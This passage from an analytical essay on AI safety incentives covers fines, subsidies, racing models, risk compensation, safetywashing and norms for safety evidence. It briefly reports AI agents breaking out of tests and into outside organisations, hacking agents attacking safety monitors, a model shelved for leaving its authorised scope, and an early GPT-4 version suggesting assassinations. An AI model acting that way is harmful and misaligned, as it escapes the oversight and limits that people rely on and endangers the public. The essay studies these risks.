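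If inspectors catch only 10% of pretenders, the average penalty falls to $4 million and the total benefit to $23 million, so the company does better by pretending. The government could make up for the weaker inspections with a penalty above $110 million, but a company with $50 million in assets couldn't pay it. If the penalty stays at $40 million, inspectors have to catch more than 27.5% of pretenders to make pretending the worse choice.

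The full $9 million counts as a reward for complying only if companies that pretend to comply can't collect it. After an accident, a court can examine the company's logs and refuse legal protection if the measure was off. But an insurer that relies on a questionnaire may give pretenders the same discount. If pretenders kept the whole $9 million unless inspectors caught them, a company would gain only another $2.7 million by complying, for a total benefit of $24.7 million.

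Another problem with a voluntary scheme is that a company can avoid the penalty by staying out. The table shows the company's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with having neither the safety measure nor the scheme.

| Scheme | Use the measure | Pretend | Stay out | Company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, 30% detection, $9 million for real users | −11 | −12 | Not allowed | Use it |
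| Compulsory, 10% detection, $9 million for real users | −11 | −4 | Not allowed | Pretend |
| Voluntary, 30% detection, $9 million for real users | −11 | −12 | 0 | Stay out |
| Voluntary, 30% detection, $21 million for every member not caught pretending | 1 | 2.7 | 0 | Join and pretend |
| Voluntary, 30% detection, $21 million for real users | 1 | −12 | 0 | Join and use it |

The third scheme meets the compliance condition but fails the participation condition, and the fourth does the reverse. The last meets both but requires $21 million a year in funding for each company. Since the measure is worth $70 million a year to society after its cost, this could still be a good use of public money. A penalty is much cheaper for the government because, when companies obey, the government pays only for inspections.

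A flat payment to every member can't repair a scheme that companies cheat. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models how an employer should pay a worker whose effort it can't fully observe. In the model, the fixed part of the worker's pay only divides the gains between worker and employer, and the worker's effort depends on the part that varies with results. Similarly, an unconditional $5 million for each member would attract more companies to the fourth scheme, but it would be worth as much to a pretender as to an honest member.

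### Rewards and punishments in a race

The table treats each company separately, but incentives also affect competitors. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which companies can punish or reward each other. Companies compete in pairs for a large prize. A safe company pays for precautions and develops at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and develops faster, say at speed 1.5. If unsafe development leads to a disaster, the company responsible loses everything it has earned. Over time, companies tend to copy strategies that earn more.

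With these speeds, the outcome without any incentives depends on how likely unsafe development is to end in disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Companies jointly earn more if they are | Most companies end up |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Two unsafe companies finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn the prize 1.5 times as quickly. That advantage disappears if they lose the prize to a disaster one time in three, which explains the 33%. Companies stay unsafe well above that level of risk because an unsafe company racing a safe one takes the whole prize unless disaster strikes. An incentive is needed only in the middle range, where the risk is above 33% but still too low for companies to choose safety on their own.

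A safe company in the model can punish an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. This slows both companies. Han and colleagues found that punishment reduces unsafe behaviour in part of the middle range even when the punisher loses as much speed as its target. If the punishment stops the unsafe company, it favours safety across the whole middle range. But punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little also discourages unsafe development when the chance of disaster is below 33%. The researchers call this over-regulation, because the companies would have earned more by taking the risk.

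Rewards avoid that problem. A safe company can speed up another safe company by sharing knowledge or staff, but this helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Suppose the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3. Safe companies that reward each other then have the advantage over unsafe ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 44%, instead of 78%. Helping this way never becomes common, because a safe company that accepts help and gives none does even better. In the middle range, rewards beat punishments only when they are large and efficient, as in this example.

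Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishments may work better once the danger is clearly high. I find their advice on punishments more convincing than their warning about over-regulation, which is based only on what the companies earn. If a disaster also harms the public, unsafe development can do society more harm than good even when the chance of disaster is well below 33%.

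The model also rewards companies with speed. In the example, two companies that reward each other develop 2.5 times as fast as two ordinary safe ones. If fast development is itself dangerous, as it is in Gan's model of three developers, such a reward could do more harm than good. A government could offer money or legal protection instead, and it wouldn't have to slow itself down to punish anyone.

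### Subsidies that backfire

Governments can also help safety-conscious companies by making their computing power cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how this affects a race between companies. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning, and a disaster harms every company.

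A discount for everyone can help or hurt, depending on how quickly safety becomes harder as models improve. If a company doubles the computing power it uses for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by this factor:

2^(*α* − *θβ*)

Here *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with the computing power spent on each, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose *α* and *β* are both ½ and the chance of disaster starts at 20%. If *θ* is ½, doubling the computing power spent on both lowers the chance to about 17%. If *θ* is 2, the chance rises to about 26%, because the higher performance creates dangers faster than the extra safety work removes them.

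Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising only the more safety-conscious company often reduces safety when that company is only somewhat more careful than its rival. The subsidy makes the careful company more competitive, so the rival cuts corners to keep up, and the careful company's extra spending on safety may not make up for that. If the less careful company got the subsidy instead, it would be under less pressure to cut corners, and its careful rival wouldn't cut many in response. As with the weak standards that Laufer and colleagues studied, the damage comes from how the other company reacts.

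This explanation applies most directly to a version of the model in which the careful company expects to lose more from a disaster. In another version, the careful company believes that safety is harder to achieve. Helping that company is then the better choice if its rival thinks safety is almost effortless and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The rule no longer holds if either company can cause one.

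A very large subsidy can let one company buy computing power so cheaply that nobody else can compete. That company no longer needs to race and can spend heavily on safety. In the model, a large enough subsidy can reduce the chance of disaster to almost nothing. This result assumes that the company would build more powerful AI only to win the race. A government would also have to be comfortable with one company having no real competitors.

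Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by calculating many cases in a model, but did not prove them mathematically. The subsidies they studied come with no conditions. Almost any developer would accept half-price computing power, but it could then spend the savings on speed. They did not study contracts that exchange a discount for a promised level of safety, leaving those to future work.

### When companies work only on what counts

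Tying a payment to safety work raises a different problem because somebody has to measure the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. These teachers may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity or creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to improve her rating.

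In the version of their model that fits this example, the burden of work depends on a worker's total effort across tasks, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. Sometimes a fixed wage with no bonus is best, even if the employer can measure part of the job perfectly.

Suppose a developer has 20 safety researchers. Ten improve its weapons filter, and ten look for dangers that nobody has described yet. A government then pays a bonus based on how many of 1,000 known dangerous questions the filter blocks. If the developer moves eight researchers to the filter, the filter blocks more of those questions and the government pays the bonus, but only two people are left to look for new dangers.

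This problem probably applies to companies too, since they are at least as good as teachers at finding out what a test rewards. Unlike a teacher, a company can use the bonus to hire more people, but that helps less when experienced safety researchers are scarce.

As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer separate the jobs, offering strong rewards to the person whose work is easy to measure and a steadier wage to the other. A government could pay for filter results and give a separate fixed grant for open-ended research. It would still have to check that the developer spent the grant on that research, but it wouldn't need to score the findings.

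### When a fine becomes a price

Sometimes a penalty increases the behaviour it is meant to prevent. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time) for parents who arrived at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

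The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published data.

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and then came to see the extra time as something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also propose an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. The parents' contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so they might have worried that a centre would eventually exclude their child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and they still knew this after the centres dropped the fine.

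The fine in the Haifa study was small, and the researchers point out that a very large one would probably have stopped parents from coming late. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in online surveys and found that fines instead reduced how late people expected to be. Survey answers about an imaginary day-care centre are weaker evidence than the behaviour of parents at real ones, but the conflict is a good reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

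Guilt is probably less important for a large company, whose lawyers already treat many fines as a cost of doing business. The explanation about information applies better to such a company. A developer that doesn't know how a government would respond to a hidden accident may fear losing permission to sell its model. If a new law sets a maximum fine of $1 million and lists no other consequence, the developer may decide it can afford to hide the accident. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by keeping more serious consequences available for repeated or deliberate violations.

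### When outside pressure weakens motivation

Some people at AI companies work on safety because they care about it. *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes two ways to influence AI researchers. Extrinsic measures, such as rules and payments, push researchers to build beneficial AI even if they don't want to, while intrinsic measures encourage them to want to. Baum argues that intrinsic measures are at least as important, and that researchers' own motives can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed.

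An extrinsic measure can fail through crowding out, in which outside pressure weakens a motive that people already had. For example, a safety team might test each model for 20 dangers because its members are worried about them. If a new law requires tests for only 12, with a long form for each, the team's manager may regard the other eight as optional, and the researchers may start to think of testing as paperwork. At a careless company that used to test for five dangers, the same law would more than double the number of tests. Crowding out is therefore mainly a risk at companies that already do more than a rule requires.

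The risk that incentives will crowd out moral motivation is hard to estimate. A company has no moral motivation of its own, so the effect would have to work through its staff, and Baum makes an argument about AI researchers but doesn't test it in an experiment. The evidence from day care is also mixed, since Metcalf and colleagues didn't find the change in moral attitudes expected from crowding out.

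Baum's suggestions are fairly easy to combine with rules. They include building social norms among AI researchers, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, and attaching a stigma to harmful AI. For instance, a regulator might ask a respected engineer to explain which past accidents a new test would have caught. This wouldn't replace penalties at a company whose managers are indifferent to safety, but it could help preserve the goodwill of researchers who care about it.

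### Why preventive measures spread slowly

Even a measure that would pay for itself can spread slowly. Preventive innovations, such as programmes to prevent addiction, require people to act now to avoid something bad later. Rogers (2002) argues in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* that they spread slowly partly because the reward is delayed. Successful prevention is also hard to see, because the bad outcome doesn't happen.

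The measure in the first worked example cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, a company with the measure has about a 90% chance of having no accident, compared with 82% for a company without it. Most likely, neither has an accident, and the company with the measure has spent $300 million for no obvious benefit. If other companies copy whichever company earns more, as in Han and colleagues' model, they will usually copy the one without the measure.

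Research on how innovations spread identifies several features that make people more likely to adopt them. *Diffusion of Innovations and HIV/AIDS* (Bertrand, 2004) uses some of these features to analyse HIV prevention, and they apply fairly easily to AI.

- **Relative advantage** is how much better the new method is than the old one. A company can make the advantage more visible by recording near misses, such as each time its software stops an agent from deleting a customer's files.
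- **Compatibility** is how well the method fits what people already do. A monitoring program that works with a hospital's existing software will meet less resistance than one that requires a new system.
- **Complexity** discourages adoption. A travel agency with no engineers is more likely to use a safeguard that comes switched on than one it has to configure.
- **Trialability** is how easily people can test the method before committing to it. Anthropic's shadow deployment of its newer weapons filter was a trial of this kind.

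These ideas come largely from studies of individuals. A large developer has staff who can calculate the value of avoiding an accident, so the fact that this benefit is invisible should matter less to it than to someone deciding whether to change a habit. It may still matter to a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit. Trials also give limited help with some measures. A company can test a filter on 1% of its traffic for a week, but it can't learn much about a six-month delay by trying a one-week delay.

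A scheme's designer can use these features to lower the cost of joining. A government could pay for a three-month trial of a monitoring program and let companies leave afterwards. This would help companies that doubt whether the program works, but a company that knows it works and finds it too expensive would probably leave when the funding ended.

### Legal protection for verified conduct

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to meet both conditions for companies that deploy AI agents. The people an agent affects would decide at regular intervals whether it may keep running. They would contribute a special currency for or against it, and each side's weight would be the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each would have a combined weight of (5 × 2)², or 100, while one opponent who contributes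 36 units would have a weight of 36, so broad support counts for more than wealth. If the agent wins by a sufficient margin and is within certified safety limits, it would get a licence for a fixed amount of computing power, and the chip would enforce that limit.

A company has little reason to give outsiders this kind of control over its product. Chandra and colleagues therefore describe three routes to adoption. A law could require the scheme for certain high-impact agents, much as regulators require independent safety boards for some clinical trials. A city, research consortium or cooperative could choose it because the agent's users are also the voters. An AI developer could use a simplified version as an internal checkpoint, without most of the outside voters. The last route is the easiest to start, but the developer can remove its own checkpoint when it becomes inconvenient.

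The scheme includes a safe harbour to attract companies. Before the agent runs, the deployer puts up a bond, a sum of money that it loses if the agent does verified harm. The deployer's liability is capped at the amount of the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits, and is uncapped otherwise.

Suppose that a company earns $12 million a year from an agent that manages a city's electricity. (All the numbers are invented.) The agent has a 5% yearly chance of causing $200 million of damage, the bond is $20 million, and the safe harbour scheme costs the company $2 million a year. If the company joins, it loses an average of $1 million of the bond a year and keeps $9 million. If it stays out and courts make it pay for all the damage, it keeps an average of $2 million. But if victims recover 10% of their losses, the company keeps $11 million by staying out. Joining is attractive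 only if victims would otherwise recover more than 30%, so a scheme like this needs courts that work reasonably well without it.

The cap applies only to conduct that the hardware can confirm, such as which model ran, how much computing power it used and whether it stayed inside its test environment. A company that secretly switches to a different model loses its protection. The hardware can't detect whether the agent hurt anyone. Determining that requires an audit or something like a court, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the scheme depends on trust. They exclude general consumer chatbots and agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. They don't fully solve the problem that a capable agent could win over the people who vote on it.

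The cap also creates moral hazard. Suppose an extra safeguard, which the hardware can't check, would halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $5 million of damage in an average year, but a company with a $20 million bond would save only $500,000. The bond also goes only to victims who had contributed to stopping the agent, so a harmed charity that had never heard of the agent would get nothing.

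A larger bond would give the company more reason to be careful but make joining less attractive. In the electricity example, the company would accept a bond of up to $160 million if courts would otherwise make it pay for all the damage, but only up to $60 million if they would otherwise make it pay for half.

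## What this means for safety researchers

Bonds, fines and tax credits change what a company gains by using a safety measure. Researchers can also change the measure itself in ways that make companies more or less likely to want it.

A company that knows about a safety technique may still leave it unused because its managers don't care about the danger, the technique is too inconvenient, or using it would make the company's product uncompetitive.

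Safety research can influence managers who care in principle but think the danger is small. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on safeguards for untrustworthy AI systems, argues that good evidence can change a developer's plans in this case. Research has the least influence on managers who don't care. Some already accept that the danger is real but expect strangers to bear the harm, so more evidence won't change their plans.

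Researchers can do much more about inconvenience, most of which doesn't affect a model's test scores. Suppose a technique required developers to write their training code in Haskell, a programming language that prevents many common bugs. The finished model might be just as good, but most machine-learning tools work with Python, so engineers would have to rebuild existing software. Other techniques require a company to do something it does badly, such as working closely with human raters, or to accept an independent team whose warnings can delay a project. A company is much more likely to use a version that fits its existing code and staff, even if that version is no more effective.

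A safety technique that makes a product uncompetitive needs either a cheaper design or a rule that applies to all competitors. Anthropic's researchers redesigned the company's weapons filter and cut its running cost from about 24% to about 1%. Engineering can do much less to reduce the cost of a deliberate six-month delay.

### Choices that make adoption easier

Redwood Research distinguishes improving safety techniques from increasing the safety budget, which is the amount of usefulness a developer will give up to reduce risk. Suppose a developer will accept a 5% loss of usefulness, and a monitoring program reduces usefulness by 4%. If a researcher cuts that loss to 1%, the developer can add another measure that reduces usefulness by up to 4% without changing its attitude to risk.

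To make improvements like this, researchers have to measure the drawbacks of safety measures as well as the benefits, on tasks that resemble real work. Huang and colleagues, for instance, needed mathematics and science tests to see how much ability a model lost when they trained it to give short refusals. Other drawbacks affect the developer's own staff, and Redwood Research suggests expressing these as a slowdown of the whole company. If engineers wait for a monitor's approval so often that they work at 80% of their usual speed, a ten-month project takes twelve and a half months, even if the monitor uses little computing power.

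A developer can also save money by using expensive safeguards only on the models that need them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to preventing misuse, which combines tests for dangerous abilities with security, access restrictions, monitoring and safeguards in the model itself. Better tests could lower the cost of this approach. If they show that a small model can't help anyone build a weapon, the developer can sell it without access restrictions and keep those restrictions for models that can.

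If researchers publish usable code, companies don't have to reconstruct the method from a paper. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) comes with code for checking whether a safety test merely measures general ability, so developers can check their own tests. Someone still has to connect research code to the company's systems and keep it working as the models change.

Auditors, insurers and courts need evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's good faith. This is one reason Redwood Research favours AI control, which means safeguards designed to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. An auditor can ask a team to play a hostile model and count how often it gets past the safeguards. It is harder to check from outside whether training has given a model good intentions. A commenter on the essay objects that AI agents are becoming good enough at hacking to attack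 the monitors themselves. This is a serious objection after the break-ins of 2026. A control test is reassuring only if the team is at least as skilled as the model.

Some researchers turn their work into a product, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa's start-up hopes to do with its chip for small screening models. A deployer could buy such a chip without reading the research. But products are a better way to spread measures that customers will pay for, such as the coding agent's file backup, than measures like the agent's limit on traffic to strangers' websites.

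### Two cases of outside work entering companies

Outsiders helped shape company practice in the case of safety frameworks. According to *Have we already lost?*, Anthropic pioneered its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR. Other developers followed with their own frameworks, but many were much less strict or less specific, and many didn't mention withdrawing a model. Anthropic later loosened its own policy. The idea probably spread because one company was willing to develop it with outsiders, and because rivals could copy the format without making the most demanding commitments.

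METR had been evaluating AI models for years, but Anthropic's offer of access similar to an employee's, announced in October 2026, came only after AI agents had broken into outside organisations and Amodei had publicly promised to admit evaluators. Researchers can prepare for such an opportunity only by having a tested method ready.

### Whether cheaper safety could increase the danger

If companies do adopt what researchers invent, they may respond by taking more risk. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because her car has become safer. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, applies the idea to AI. The argument has five steps:

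1. A developer limits its models' abilities, or delays releasing them, partly because it fears a disaster.
2. Safety research makes a model with any given level of ability less dangerous.
3. The developer can now gain more by building or releasing a more capable model.
4. It does so, which adds new risk.
5. The new risk may be greater than the risk that the research removed.

In Trammell's basic model, a single developer chooses how capable to make its system. The chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−*x*/*s*), where *x* is the system's capability, measured by its value to the developer, and *s* is the amount of safety work. The risk therefore depends only on the ratio of capability to safety work. If safety work doubles and capability less than doubles, the added capability only partly offsets the safety work, and the risk still falls. If capability exactly doubles, it fully offsets the safety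 work, and the risk stays the same. If capability more than doubles, the extra safety work has made a disaster more likely.

The developer's choice depends on *k*, the value it would keep by building nothing and would lose in a disaster. It maximizes its expected value by choosing *x* = *s* − *k*.

Suppose that *k* is $10 billion and that research doubles *s* from 20 to 40, also in billions of dollars. Before the research, the developer builds a system worth $10 billion, and the chance of disaster is 39%. Afterwards it would like to build one worth $30 billion, three times as much, but the technology may not allow it. The table shows what happens under different technical limits. (The formula is Trammell's, but the numbers are invented.)

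| Most that a system could be worth | Chance of disaster after the research | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 22% | None |
| $15 billion | 31% | Partial |
| $20 billion | 39% | Full |
| $30 billion or more | 53% | More than full |

If the developer had nothing to lose (*k* = 0) and faced no technical limit, it would double capability along with safety, and the chance of disaster would stay at 63%.

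Competition gives companies another reason to trade a safety gain for performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of rival companies that can give up safety for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, written by the group that built the app with Trager, explains how AI systems can remain as risky as before even after a safety breakthrough that every company knows about, because each company uses it to push performance further. Companies that ignore safety are an exception. They already build the most capable systems they can, so a safety improvement makes those systems safer. Companies that hold back performance somewhat for safety may respond to a small safety improvement by holding back less.

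Trammell and Modeling Cooperation disagree about how likely the worst case, a more-than-full offset, is. Trammell expects it whenever a developer has something to lose and is holding back a great deal. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice, because in their model it requires restrictive assumptions, including that the safety improvement works at every level of performance. Trammell's formula also makes this assumption, which is often false. A filter that stops today's models from explaining how to make a nerve agent might fail on a much more capable model, so a developer couldn't rely on it when deciding whether to build one. In Gan's model of three developers, the offset from more productive safety research is only partial.

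The evidence from other fields is mixed. Peltzman found in 1975 that drivers largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. Trammell reports that the evidence for the effect is especially strong in NASCAR, a motor-racing series in which going slightly faster can win the race. AI developers are in a similar position, which is a good reason to take the argument seriously.

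One commenter replied that developers weren't showing any "meaningful restraint". If they are already going as fast as they can, they have no caution to give up, and safety research only reduces the risk. Trammell mostly agreed about the situation in 2024 but thought it might well change. By autumn 2026, developers were showing more restraint. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A cheap technique that mostly fixed this fault could lead OpenAI to release the model, exposing the public to whatever risk remained.

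Companies also take time to respond, so research can lower the risk for a while even if they eventually offset it. And some research should make them more cautious, such as tests that reveal dangers they had underestimated. Trammell also suggests policies that cap capability, which would work like the $10 billion limit in the table. Under that limit, the same research cuts the chance of disaster from 39% to 22%.

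### The argument that research slows the wrong companies

*P(doom)* is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion to Trammell's by another route. It rests on four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster, so leads grow.
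2. Cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong policy work, cautious companies adopt more of the safety measures that researchers propose than reckless companies do.

Each new measure then slows the cautious companies further, until a reckless one leads.

The first premise is doubtful because advances spread between companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking, as Redwood Research notes. The second holds for long delays, but a filter that adds 1% to running costs would hardly slow anyone. The third is plausible, though outsiders can't easily tell which companies are cautious, and good grades in the AI Safety Index didn't predict whose agents would break out of their tests. The history of safety frameworks supports the fourth, since many rivals adopted weaker versions.

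Cautious companies might also stop being cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind. If companies behave the same way, a measure that makes a careful developer lose its lead could also make it less careful.

This argument is strongest for expensive measures, so making a technique cheaper would answer much of it. That wouldn't address Trammell's argument about risk compensation, which is a problem with effective measures. A rule that applied to all companies would help with both problems if it required the measure and also limited how much extra risk companies could take in response. The essay recommends spending more on lobbying and policy work, ideally without cutting research budgets. Regulators would still need research to know what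 to require.

### The bias toward convenient measures

Researchers who want their work used may choose the projects that companies will accept most readily, even when a project less likely to be adopted would reduce risk more on average. Suppose a filter has a 90% chance of adoption and would cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, while a rule for halting dangerous training runs has a 10% chance of adoption and would cut it by 4 points. The filter reduces the risk by 0.18 points on average and the halting rule by 0.4, so the halting rule is worth more than twice as much, even though it probably won't be adopted. The difference is larger if the company would have built the filter anyway.

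In Redwood Research's essay, the writer worries about having made this mistake. Thinking from a company's point of view taught them to avoid impractical suggestions, but may also have distracted them from how to bring about major changes. They now put relatively more weight on pushing companies to accept bigger sacrifices, but still expect techniques that demand little of a company to be valuable to the few employees who care enough to install them.

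Cost is also a poor guide to which measures get adopted when the pressure to adopt them comes from people with other priorities. A company facing criticism from its staff may choose whatever satisfies the critics, and a regulator may choose what it can check. Redwood Research advises judging measures in these situations by their political feasibility, which includes how easy they are to understand, who supports them and whether anyone can verify them. An expensive measure can be politically feasible. A six-month release delay, for example, is easy to explain and verify.

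### Which alignment work public funders should support

Governments and foundations can pay for research that companies neglect. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out that alignment work often makes an AI system both less dangerous and more useful, and that companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. They advise public funders to start with the projects that reduce risk the most relative to the usefulness they add. On an invented scale, a project that reduces risk by 6 and adds 1 to usefulness would come before one that reduces risk by 10 and adds 20, because a company would probably pay for the second itself. A funder with a large budget could then work down the list.

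This advice conflicts with choosing work that is easy to adopt, because the projects at the top of the list are the ones companies have the least commercial reason to use. A funder that follows the advice should therefore ask who will make companies adopt the results. That might be a regulator or an insurer, and researchers could design their evidence for that audience from the start.

Guest and colleagues describe four ways in which alignment work could increase large-scale risks:

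- It may advance AI capabilities more than it advances safeguards.
- It may make people think a system is safer than it is.
- It may make a system safe enough for a company to release but still too dangerous for society, which they call a "dangerous valley".
- It may make a system obey somebody who wants to do harm.

The dangerous valley can exist even when everyone knows the true risk. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $100 million to its developer and nothing to anyone else. A disaster would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $9 billion. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the developer's expected loss from a disaster is $200 million, which is more than the release is worth, so it doesn't release the model. Research then reduces the chance to 5%. The developer's expected loss from a disaster falls to $50 million, so it releases the model, but society's expected loss, including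 the developer's, is $500 million. The model is in the valley when the chance of disaster is between 1% and 10%.

To prevent this, Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let regulators block a release. They also suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risk. They expect public support for alignment work to be highly beneficial if such precautions are in place.

Training can make a model more helpful without making it safe. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to avoid harm. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but a funder that judged models only by helpfulness would have considered it a success.

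### Safetywashing in research

Researchers have incentives of their own. A paper that reports progress on safety can attract funding and attention even if the progress comes from a general improvement in the model's capabilities. This is a form of safetywashing, which means presenting products as safer than they are, or work as safety progress when it is not.

Ren and colleagues examined how easily common safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, allow this. They combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into a single capability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated.

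Scores on two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with general capability, at 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, benchmarks meant to measure capability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on alignment.

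When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, a better score is weak evidence that a new safety technique worked. The benchmark can still be useful, since a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. To test the technique itself, researchers can compare two models of equal general ability, only one of which uses it. Ren and colleagues also recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, but they caution that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

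False progress is especially harmful if a developer acts on it. In the risk compensation example, suppose the developer believes that research has doubled *s* from 20 to 40, but *s* is still 20. The developer then builds the $30 billion system if the technology allows, and the chance of disaster rises from 39% to 78%. If the research had worked, the chance would have been 53%.

### Norms for safety evidence

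*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for documenting and checking safety claims. Its central idea is that a claim needs stronger evidence if being wrong would cause severe or irreversible harm. If a model passes 99.9% of safety tests, Navaie would focus mostly on the 0.1% it failed.

In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five good practices.

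| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Explicitly discussing remaining risk or uncertainty | 90% |
| Reporting results for the worst case or under attack | 40% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% |
| Complete reporting | 10% |
| Citing independent verification of the central claim | 0% |

Navaie scored the papers alone, and the sample is small. Even a result of zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second scorer, is under way. The pilot still suggests that alignment researchers are much better at admitting what they don't know than at getting others to check their claims. An insurer or court that relied on one of these papers would mostly be relying on claims that only its authors had checked.

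The code has four levels of disclosure to allow for legitimate secrecy, so a researcher wouldn't have to publish instructions for getting past a weapons filter. It also includes measures against gaming, because researchers could learn to satisfy a checklist without doing better work. Navaie claims that following the code would make evidence easier for outsiders to check, not that it would show an AI system to be safe. In a trial on eight papers, scorers agreed fairly closely, which shows that people can apply the code but not that it improves research.

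A researcher who follows the code when colleagues don't is at a disadvantage. If independent replication adds six months to every project, colleagues who skip it will publish more papers and may win the next grant. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem and designed the scoring system for use by funders, laboratories, journals and conferences. A funder could require replication from every applicant and include its cost in the grant, so careful researchers would no longer have to compete with colleagues who skip it.
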